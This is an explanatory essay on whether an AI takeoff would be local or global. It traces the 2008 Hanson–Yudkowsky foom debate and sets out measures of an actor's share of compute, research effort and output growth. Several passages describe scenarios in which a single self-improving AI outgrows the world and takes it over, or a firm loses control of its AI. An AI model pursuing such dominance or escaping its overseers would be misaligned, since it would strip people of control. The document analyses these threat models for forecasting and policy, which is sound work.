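# Local and global AI takeoff since the 2008 foom debate

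## What makes an AI takeoff local or global

An AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence makes capability or output grow far faster than before. The takeoff is local if one actor grows so much faster than the rest that it comes to hold most of the total. It is global if many actors accelerate together, through trade and shared knowledge, so that no single actor's share approaches the whole. The distinction goes back to a 2008 exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two forecasters who agree that AI will multiply the world's output tenfold can still disagree about most of the consequences if one expects a single laboratory to hold the gains and the other expects them to spread everywhere.

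Most forecasts of a takeoff involve a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build their successors, and better successors help more. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a progression from a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating a new AI, through systems that do 2%, 5% and 50%, to one that does all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. This loop is already partly under way inside the leading companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic in which AI's share of the company's approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to above 80% in May 2026.

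The wider economy shows much weaker signs of a takeoff. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rates twelve economic indicators for signs of explosive growth. Seven are neutral, three give mild evidence and two give strong evidence. Output growth is near its historical average, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff. This is compatible with the figures from inside the companies, because AI capability and economic output are different quantities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats how fast capabilities improve separately from how fast they transform the economy. Either capability or economic output can take off, locally or globally.

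### The two pictures

In the usual picture of a local takeoff, called "foom" in the 2008 debate, one small AI project outgrows the rest of the world economy. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a short version of this scenario by Hanson, who thinks it unlikely. One AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are negligible on a world scale. The team finds a big innovation in AI software architecture and applies it to the system. The team and the AI then quickly find several related innovations, which they keep secret. The AI becomes more effective at innovation, or at theft, than the whole rest of the world, even though the rest of the world has its own AIs and is busy innovating and guarding its property. The resources under the AI's control grow until they exceed those of the remaining world economy, and the whole process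 takes days to months.

In a global takeoff, the AI may be just as good as in a local one, but its makers sell it, and the buyers speed up too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives an example. Suppose American companies lead in AI and their systems supply cheap thinking. Thinking is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and physical labor, most of which are outside the United States. So American AI instructs workers in an existing German factory on how to build better robots, and those robots build the next generation in Germany too. If several AI companies compete for the German customer, the customer may keep most of the gain. The AI company, the factory and the factory's suppliers all grow faster than before, and none of them necessarily outgrows the others.

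### One total, two distributions

Suppose world output rises from 100 to 1,000 in two years, and one firm produces 1 of the original 100. The growth in total output doesn't determine how much of the 1,000 that firm will produce.

| | Start | After two years | Average doubling time | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A: the firm | 1 | 850 | 2.5 months | from 1% to 85% |
| World A: everyone else | 99 | 150 | 40 months | from 99% to 15% |
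| World B: the firm | 1 | 10 | 7.2 months | 1% throughout |
| World B: everyone else | 99 | 990 | 7.2 months | 99% throughout |

The actor is the unit whose growth we track, here a firm. Its share is its fraction of a stated total, here world output. Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows tenfold in 24 months doubles about 3.3 times, so its doubling time is about 7.2 months. Total growth is the same in both worlds, but world A had a local takeoff and world B had a global one.

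Only a difference between growth rates makes a takeoff local. The firm in world B has grown tenfold in two years, but so has everyone else, so its share of total output has not changed. If x is the firm's output and y is everyone else's, the share is x/(x + y), which depends only on the ratio of x to y, so multiplying both by ten leaves it the same. Forethought makes the same point about countries: if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

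No one in world A has to get poorer, either. By Forethought's rough figure, countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. "Everyone else" in world A doubles output every 40 months, which is growth about nine times as fast. People there might well feel that they were living through a boom, even though their share of total output had collapsed.

For most of the first year, an observer who looked only at the firm's share of world output would also see little more than a successful company. If the firm and everyone else in world A each grow at a steady rate, the firm has less than 5% of world output after six months and about 19% after a year, and it passes half in the eighteenth month. On those assumptions, the two worlds have the same total output only at the start and the finish, and world A has less in between.

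### How fast, how smooth, how local

"Fast" has more than one meaning in this literature. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured a takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. He called minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead. He defined a slow takeoff, which would still be very rapid by historical standards, as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before it completes its first one-year doubling.

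Growth is exponential if the doubling time is constant, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation common in models of self-improving AI, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly current capability contributes to further growth. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, which means that A would become infinite at a finite date. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first took 12 months, the next would take 6, then 3, and A would become infinite after 24 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen, and shows that some curves grow faster than any exponential without reaching an asymptote. The equation can describe either local or global takeoff,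 because A can stand for the capability of one project or of the whole world.

Speed, smoothness and locality are therefore separate questions: how quickly the total rises, whether it rises in jumps, and who has it at the end. World B, with a steady doubling time of 7.2 months, is fast, smooth and global. World A at steady rates is also smooth, but it is local. Real forecasts also mix the answers. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements about AI risk, ascribes to Hanson a very fast but global takeoff, in which the economy doubles in weeks to months while capability stays dispersed among many comparable systems. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a personal wiki, lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting a single project to get massively ahead without a discontinuity. The textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, likewise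 separates speed from continuity and from "polarity", its word for how concentrated power is among AI systems.

The answers can still be correlated. If capability arrives in one large jump, some project presumably makes that jump first, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a sudden jump as strong grounds for expecting capability to start out in one place. Speed alone is weaker evidence, because the same model allows for an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop so strong that progress becomes almost vertical over a large range) in which every project accelerates uniformly and none can pull ahead.

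### Local to what?

Whether a takeoff counts as local can depend on whether the actor is a firm, as assumed so far, or a country. If the 850 units in world A belong to a country with a thousand firms of equal size, that country has gone from 1% of world output to 85%, and the takeoff is local to it. But each firm produces only 0.85 units, less than 0.1% of the world's 1,000, so the growth is widely dispersed among firms. Britain's industrial revolution followed a somewhat similar pattern on a smaller scale. The country's share of world output rose eightfold, by Forethought's figure, and production was spread across many separate mills, mines and workshops.

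A takeoff can also be global when output is counted by territory but local when it is counted by owner. If one American company came to own the German factory in the earlier illustration and others like it on every continent, output would rise in many countries at once while that company's share of it grew.

A group's share of the total grows as more actors are counted in it, up to 100% for the whole world. So a claim that some group "holds most of the total" means little unless we know how broad the group is and whether it already held most of the total. The United States has about a quarter of world output today, by Forethought's estimate, while the United States and its allies together have more than half. Forethought asks whether a country, a trading bloc or a single company could outgrow the world. It considers this less likely for a company than for a country, but still "strikingly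 plausible". A claim that a takeoff will be local should therefore specify both the actor and the total used to measure its share.

### Why it matters

Whether a takeoff is local affects who can respond to it. A fast takeoff leaves everyone short of time in both worlds, but in world B the rivals, customers and public agencies that might object to what a firm is doing have tools about as good as the firm's own. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can think and act far better than the rest. They also argue that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that the spread of capability to others could help keep the checks in place. Ord sees self-improvement itself as a danger because it would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind,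 making a winner-take-all dynamic more likely.

By the end of the two years, a regulation that binds the one firm in world A covers 85% of world output, while the same regulation in world B covers 1%. Chan and colleagues think that the strictest reporting and auditing duties are most warranted for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability, or whose systems pass some fixed threshold of that ability. The choice between these criteria may hardly matter in a local takeoff, because the leader meets both and may be the only company that does. In a global takeoff, a fixed threshold would cover more and more companies as their systems improved, while a frontier rule would miss most of the growth. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government with badly drafted powers could slow research at every company except a favourite, which would make a world like B somewhat more like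 A.

The two worlds also differ in whose values count. In world A, whoever directs the firm has a say in what 85% of the world's output is used for, or the AI does if the firm has lost control of it. Such a large share does not by itself amount to control over everyone else, let alone to what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. But a mistake in the firm's aims would affect most of the economy. In world B, the same mistake would at first affect only a hundredth of it, and the outcome would depend far more on how thousands of actors bargain and compete.

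This is partly why the distinction has affected arguments about how urgent AI safety is. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a post on Hanson's blog, grants that if a local explosion might come soon, it could make sense for people well beyond those directly involved to worry today about keeping control of a rogue AI. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replies to Hanson by listing reasons other than the possibility of one AI taking over the world to work urgently on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

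## How the 2008 debate arrived at locality

From June to December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how machine intelligence would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller and the transcript of a live rematch. The two had already disagreed in 1998, when Hanson argued on a mailing list that if half a dozen big insights explained most AI progress, anyone who understood a short page listing them would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else. He thought this was very far from true and concluded that progress must depend on lots of little insights. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied by citing new research against the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations.

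At first, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky spoke of local or global takeoffs. In June 2008 Hanson did complain that Yudkowsky's theory dealt with growth rates and had so far left out "transition inequality", meaning how unevenly the gains from a jump in growth would be distributed. About forty posts later, he had decided that transition inequality accounted for most of their disagreement.

### UberTool and Engelbart

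On 12 November Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering an odd business plan. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions repeatedly improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main advances to itself and work on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. Hanson wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

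The next day Hanson offered a real candidate for UberTool. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. It is hard to think of a better head start in so general a technology, yet the team displaced nobody. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools had never made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. On 15 November he asked those who worry that a small team of AI minds could improve itself until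 it took over the world why that was any more reasonable than UberTool.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and that this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. A better mouse doesn't change its user's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the designer. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence against a local takeoff by a team of people with better tools, but much weaker evidence about an AI that redesigns itself.

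### A complaint about a title

Hanson's next post, on 16 November, asked more generally how much better the best product will be than the second best, or the average, when several firms compete to make the next generation of lawnmower or cell phone. He listed fifteen factors that affect this gap. It widens if past wins make further wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if the firms need inputs from one another, share technical standards, or leak information that competitors can copy. Hanson argued that anyone worried about one competitor dominating the next really big innovation should try to strengthen the factors that narrow the gap.

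Hanson called his post "Friendliness Factors", and Yudkowsky objected to the title. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI's values and final behaviour, so a mind more powerful than everything around it could still be quite friendly if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson's list was about who gets ahead and by how much, and Yudkowsky thought any title other than "Local vs. Global Takeoff" was needlessly confusing. Hanson apologised and reworded a sentence but kept the title. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own.

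The two terms first appeared in the debate as a suggested headline, and from the start they distinguished the size of a lead from what the leader does with it.

### Less than 1% and more than 10%

Two days later, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They differed modestly on the route, with Hanson expecting emulations of human brains to come first and Yudkowsky expecting "hand-coded" AI, which programmers write directly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed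 to put it at over 10%.

The 10% is Hanson's interpretation of Yudkowsky's position, and Yudkowsky did not give that figure himself. In his reply printed in the book, Yudkowsky did not comment on the number and objected only that the mathematician I. J. Good deserved the credit for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The odds also cover only a narrow event. They exclude a local takeoff by a country or by a firm that runs thousands of AIs, and any local takeoff that the rest of the world can see coming for a year.

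Hanson's alternative to foom also involved very fast growth. He expected the next great speedup to take a few years at most, and the world economy to double every week to every month afterwards. He puts the present doubling time at about fifteen years, so growth would be between 180 and 780 times as fast, or the "two or three orders of magnitude" of his later posts. If output doubled every month for two years, it would become about 17 million times as large.

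### Three transitions

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimates that the population grew from about 10,000 protohumans some two million years ago to about 4 million modern humans at the end of the hunting and gathering era. At a steady rate, that is one doubling every quarter of a million years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and industry brought another jump in the growth rate. Hanson's argument about locality is that the first movers in each transition gained a smaller advantage than those in the one before.

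| Way of life | Doubling time | What became of everyone else, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering, from about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | Humans displaced their rivals, who could neither copy them nor trade with them |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | Roughly half of the spread came from farmers taking territory, half from locals who copied them and interbred with them |
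| Industry, from about 200 years ago | about 15 years | Northern Europe gained a great deal, but its regions needed one another and other people could copy them |
| The next transition | a week to a month | Most of the economy speeds up together |

The right-hand column mixes different measures. Hanson's fifty-fifty split for farming is about territory and ancestry, while for industry he was thinking about wealth and power. The answer for industry also depends on whether the actor is a city or a region, so a trend towards equality that holds for cities may not hold for regions. At the live debate in 2011, Hanson said that Edinburgh, where he placed the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, didn't take over the world, but he conceded that northern Europe came closer to doing so.

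Yudkowsky objected to the choice of cases. He wrote on 18 November that extrapolation works for problems drawn from a set of similar problems but fails for things without precedent, because people end up arguing about which earlier cases count as similar. His own comparison was with the origin of life. The first molecule that copied itself had nothing to exchange improvements with, because nothing else around it was searching for any, and every living thing descends from it. He counted the arrival of human minds as another event on that scale, and thought that farming set too low a standard. He complained that to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the one word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

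Hanson answered that everyone makes sense of new things with concepts learned from old ones. His own concepts came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, while Yudkowsky had worked his out for himself. Hanson still gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series of past transitions would not continue roughly as it had.

Neither list can settle much, since one has three or four events and the other has two. Hanson's explanation for his list may be more useful than the trend. He attributed the vast leads of life over non-life, and of humans over other animals, to the enormous difficulty of passing innovations across those boundaries. Farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because their knowledge leaked. But if one AI project can't use what another has learned, just as chimpanzees couldn't use human innovations, Hanson's own explanation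 predicts a local takeoff.

### "AI Go Foom"

Hanson kept asking Yudkowsky to state his main argument. When no such statement came, he wrote a version himself and called it "AI Go Foom". (The book dates this post to 10 November, which can't be right, because it quotes one from the 18th.)

In Hanson's version, a machine intelligence can rewrite all of its source code and redesign all of its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that focuses on improving itself gets faster at it as it gets smarter. So, all else equal, a machine's intelligence must grow faster than a human brain's. A system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If the difference in growth rates is large enough, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

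Yudkowsky, who said he was writing in a rush, replied with the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at constant speed, a graph of its position against time is a straight line. If its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. He thought something similar would happen to an AI that put much of its output into improving its own ability to improve. Its progress would stay flat until it passed a certain threshold, and then it would foom.

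Neither version gives a reason for the takeoff to be local, which would require the leader to have something that other AI projects lack. Hanson's summary compares a machine with a human brain, but every AI project would have the advantages of being a machine. In 2011 Hanson explicitly refused to count silicon and self-modifiable code as reasons for one team's lead, because all the competing teams would have them too.

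### A global takeoff through copied brains

On 22 November Hanson described the scenario he understood best, whole-brain emulation, in which computers run working copies of particular human brains. He first called these copies "bots" and later "ems". He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Since he couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, he thought rivals could quickly copy a successful approach, and he doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would still have to make its bots cheap through many small improvements, get them past regulators, and find customers who could reorganise their work around them, with leaks at every stage. Some owners would make many trillions of dollars, and a leading nation might even dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but the bots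 would soon speed up the entire world economy.

Shulman thought that copying minds would help keep a leading project united. A project could scan a few experts who share an ideology, run millions of copies with exactly the same aims, and buy up much of the world's existing hardware. Hanson answered that projects seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, that even twins fight, and that human projects leak far more to one another than humans ever did to chimps. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. If he is right, the main concern is a project led by a state, which may care less about profit and more about secrecy than the firms Hanson described.

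In the same thread, Yudkowsky objected that emulations would just be people in silicon, and that they would not put up for long with slower biological humans trading them and putting them to work. His last comment was "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and said that anyone who expected a particular foom to be an exception therefore needed to give a positive argument for it.

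### The collective foom

Posts such as "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK" discussed whether a leader would dominate everyone else, which is a separate question from locality. Yudkowsky then turned to locality on 3 December in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He described the global scenario he thought Hanson believed in, and warned that he might be attacking a straw man.

In this scenario, many diverse AIs each match or surpass humans in their own speciality, but none does everything that people do. They trade knowledge and even skills widely. Together with their owners and the surrounding economy, they undergo a collective foom that none of them could achieve alone. The benefits spread through a worldwide network of suppliers and trade partners. This network includes existing people and companies, though they may make up a shrinking part of the new economy. Growth compounds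 as it does today, but with a much shorter doubling time.

Yudkowsky disagreed with almost all of this. He argued that human abilities come from many parts of the brain passing information to one another, so an AI with human-like skill at biology research and nothing else would be like a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He granted that a machine could beat people at chess in its own narrow way, but he thought a job that requires forming new hypotheses would need a whole mind, which could learn many other jobs too. He also expected AIs with different designs to find it very hard to trade what they had learned, so each AI's improvements would stay with that AI.

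The comparison to compound interest also seemed wrong to him. Technology was already advancing roughly exponentially while researchers' brains stayed the same. If the researchers improved along with the technology, each doubling should take less time than the last.

Yudkowsky then granted, for the sake of argument, that there would be a whole trading community of AIs, as Hanson expected. The AIs might share everything among themselves, but biological neurons would still fire at most a hundred times a second, and people would be "like a country that no one can invest in". A takeoff could thus be global among AIs and still leave humanity as a whole behind. Yudkowsky thought a local foom was far more likely, but a global one wouldn't have reassured him.

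### The sticking point

On 7 December Hanson decided he had no more time for the discussion and wrote "Wrapping Up". He repeated that historical trends suggested watching for a transition to a much faster global growth rate, sometime in the next century and lasting several years. By contrast, he understood Yudkowsky to expect a single AI to grow within a few weeks, largely by internal means, from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. After discussing growth mathematics, property rights and insurance for dangerous AIs, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

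Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers, common technical standards and plenty of shared material. Their AIs improve mostly by accumulating more and better knowledge, and basic design matters little. In such a world the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly, but Hanson found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. To do that, the project would need a series of powerful design insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness, and so helped it find the next, would multiply its power by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough.

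A few days later, Hanson guessed that to go from far less capable than one person to able to outdo the entire human population, the AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right. He pictured some number of years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more improvement after that.

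Yudkowsky was also willing to give up the one-week timescale. On 11 December he wrote that a foom lasting two years, about a hundred times as long, would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

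Yudkowsky's best-developed mathematical model of growth, from 8 December, describes a global takeoff in a civilization of emulated researchers who live on the computers they design. Let t be clock time and s the time the researchers experience, and suppose that their computers' speed is eˢ, so that it grows exponentially with the thinking they have done. Faster computers let them experience more time per hour, which gives ds/dt = eˢ. The solution is s = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. The computers' speed is then 1/(C − t), which would become infinite when t reaches C. Yudkowsky claimed this only for as long as computing power would otherwise have kept growing exponentially. Hanson didn't trust such equations, because in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up and the result is usually still exponential. Even if the equation is right, everyone in that civilization gets the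 faster computers, so the model supports superexponential growth but doesn't explain how one project would get ahead of the others.

### Later rounds

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that, compared with the industrial and farming revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would "soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world". This is a weaker claim than the one in "Setting the Stage". A country that ended up with 40% of the world economy might have won Yudkowsky the motion, even though he had a very different outcome in mind.

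Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed, in which a small team combines published research with some deep insights of its own to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He compared existing AI projects to species, which share genes internally but otherwise develop separately. Hanson replied that the thing in the basement would have to outcompete the rest of the world, which Captain Nemo does in fiction but nobody has done in reality. He again accepted that the world as a whole could grow very quickly, but said, "The issue is, how local will it be?" Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and 20 more people than before had no opinion. Hanson counted this as a win, but added that contrarians usually win such debates.

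Yudkowsky meanwhile disliked what he called "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on a favourite analogy and refuses to look at the mechanism. Hanson replied in "Foom Debate, Again", in February 2013, that no law of nature made AI resemble farming. He used past transitions only for a weak starting estimate of how often such events occur, what causes them and how unequal the gains are. Dozens of factors in growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. He argued that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and so probably wouldn't cause a fourth jump unless there was some special reason to expect it. That seems a fair starting point, but it is of limited use once there is direct evidence about how AI projects grow and what they share.

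Hanson's strictest definition of a local explosion, in which one small team's AI outgrows the world economy in days to months, comes from *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of emulations. In the passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Hanson compares this scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic and gives fifteen arguments against it in one sentence. He argues, for example, that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that high-level design has mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research. One reader commented that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he flatly asserts, and Muehlhauser, who admires Hanson as a critic, agreed. Rejecting this scenario also leaves open others that fall outside the definition, such as a company overtaking the rest of the world in two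 years with everyone watching.

Hanson gave slightly less dramatic numbers in a later recap. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes him as expecting a transition sometime in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. In AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says what might change his view on locality: examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

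Events since 2008 have also raised problems for Yudkowsky's picture. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online discussion of whose predictions turned out better, one participant argues that computing power has mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected, and that he greatly overrated clever algorithms and hard thinking. If so, a small, unnoticed project in a basement probably couldn't take the lead, because it wouldn't have room for enough computers. But an actor that already held a large part of the world's computing power could still outgrow everyone else.

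## Ways to measure one actor's share of a takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled on a measure of locality. The "larger fraction of the future world" in their 2011 motion could mean wealth, territory or computers. The choice matters because a company can be far ahead on one measure and tiny on another.

### Which definitions depend on who grows

Many definitions of takeoff do not concern locality. Barnett (2020) collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed.

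Only a few of Barnett's entries depend on which actor grows. Two are Yudkowsky's foom and Hanson's rejection of it. Barnett warns readers not to mistake Hanson's position for a forecast of slow growth. In a third, from the technologist Eric Drexler, self-improvement is a matter of degree, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself with almost no outside help.

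Other definitions of takeoff measure time or totals rather than one actor's share. Bostrom's categories are lengths of clock time, and he brought in locality only because he thought it would start to matter in a takeoff of days or less. Tobias Baumann's definition is based on how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of the world's economic activity. But it counts all AIs together and compares them with all people, so the share could reach 100% even if the AIs had a million different owners.

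The most widely used definition of takeoff speed, from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is based on doublings of world output. Suppose world output rises from 100 to 200 units over four years and then to 400 in the fifth. This is a slow takeoff because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. If everyone's output quadruples, a firm that began with 1 unit ends with 4 and still has 1% of the total. If that firm produces all of the extra 300 units, it ends with 301, or 75% of the total. The takeoff is slow in both cases because the definition uses only total output.

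Christiano expected speed and locality to go together. He thought weaker AI would transform the world before the strongest AI arrived, and that others were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This was a prediction, not part of his definition, so anyone who uses the definition still has to ask separately who produces the output.

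### The lead over the next best

The most familiar measure of a leader's advantage is its distance from the runner-up. If A₁ is the leader's capability and A₂ the follower's, the lead is either the ratio A₁/A₂ or a length of time. Lead time is the L for which A₂(t + L) = A₁(t), the time the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. Both measures need scores for the two actors on the same test, and lead time also needs dates. Nobody can know the lead time until the follower reaches that level, so the usual substitute is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which can differ from the lead time if progress is speeding up.

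The capability ratio can also change while the lead time stays the same. If both actors double their capability every d months, a lead of L months gives a ratio of A₁/A₂ = 2^(L/d). A six-month lead therefore means a factor of 1.4 when capability doubles once a year and a factor of 64 when it doubles every month. If doubling sped up, a headline that the follower is "still six months behind" could remain true while the capability gap became enormous.

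Another problem with test scores is that many have a ceiling. If the leader scores 99% and the follower 90%, the gap will almost certainly shrink, however their underlying abilities change. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls a metric "meek" if a developer who outspends its rivals by orders of magnitude gains only a temporary advantage on it. Better hardware and algorithms increase what a fixed budget can buy, so the poorer developer reaches the same scores later. On a metric without such a limit, the gap can last. The paper doesn't assume that every dangerous capability is meek, so a closing gap on one test is weak evidence about other capabilities.

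Even a perfect measure of the leader's lead over second place would leave out everyone further behind. A leader that is 10% better than its only rival has about half of the field's total capability, while one that is 10% better than each of a thousand rivals has about a thousandth.

### Shares of computing power and research effort

A share of compute avoids that problem because it compares one actor with the whole field. It is the actor's computing power divided by the sum of everyone's, or Cᵢ/ΣCⱼ. The research group Epoch AI publishes most of the relevant estimates. Its database *AI Chip Owners* uses a unit called the H100-equivalent. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of low-precision operations per second divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

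An actor's share of computing power depends heavily on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. *AI Chip Owners* credits rented computing power to the cloud company that owns it, which leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with very little. A second database, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), counts what each laboratory uses, and OpenAI ranks first by the median estimate. Use seems the better measure of who can train a model this year, but ownership may matter more in a crisis, when a cloud company could decide to keep its chips for itself.

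The total is uncertain too, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, or 8.5% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold. If the delay is three months, only about 16 million were running and OpenAI's share was nearer 11%. If the delay is six months, its share was about 14%.

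Of two actors with the same computing power, one may use most of it to answer customers and the other to build its next model. For a takeoff driven by AI research, the better measure is probably an actor's share of research effort, rᵢCᵢ/ΣrⱼCⱼ, where C is an actor's computing power and r is the fraction it devotes to research and training. Suppose one laboratory has 20% of the world's compute and uses a quarter of it for research, while a second has 10% and uses three quarters. The second uses 50% more compute for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after using a larger share for research in 2024.

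*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report in detail how they divide their compute among uses, from early training runs to the coding agents their own researchers use. It rates this measurement as moderately to highly feasible, since companies already track their computing costs closely, and expects the main difficulty to be sorting the uses into categories. Outsiders have only spending figures, which are much coarser. If the proportion of compute used by internal agents grew relative to the proportion serving customers, that would suggest that AI is doing more of the research, not merely that the company is getting bigger.

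Compute is still only an input, and the formula leaves out human researchers. It also treats an hour of computing as equally productive everywhere. A laboratory with an algorithm that makes its experiments ten times as informative could do most of the world's useful research with a tenth of the world's chips.

### Shares of output and of growth

An actor's share of world output is yᵢ/Y, where yᵢ is the actor's output and Y is the world's. Countries have good data for this because they publish national accounts. A firm's output should be measured by value added, which is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs. An AI company that pays most of its revenue to cloud providers therefore contributes much less than its total sales. But measured output can also understate a company's role. A reader's comment on Barnett's post pointed out that AI companies will make no profit from AI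 if it becomes a commodity. Most of the benefit would then go to users, and a company whose models ran half the economy might have a small share of measured output.

A share of output also reflects everything that happened before the takeoff. The share of growth deals with the takeoff alone:

share of world growth = (actor's initial share × actor's growth rate) ÷ world growth rate

In the earlier example, output in both worlds rises from 100 to 1,000 over two years, a growth rate of 900%. The firm in world A grows from 1 to 850, or by 84,900%, so its share of growth is 1% × 84,900 ÷ 900, or about 94%. The firm in world B grows by 900%, like everyone else, so its share of growth is 1%. An actor's share of output rises only while its share of growth is larger than its share of output.

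This makes the share of growth an early signal. If growth rates stay steady, the firm in world A has produced 29% of all the growth after six months, while its share of output is still below 5%. After a year, it has produced 55% of the growth.

The same calculation works, very roughly, for a real company. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its other figures imply that world output is a little over $100 trillion. If output grows by 3% a year, Anthropic ended the quarter with less than 0.03% of world output but contributed between 2% and 3% of the quarter's growth. Both percentages are too high because they use revenue instead of value added, but the share of growth is still about a hundred times the share of output.

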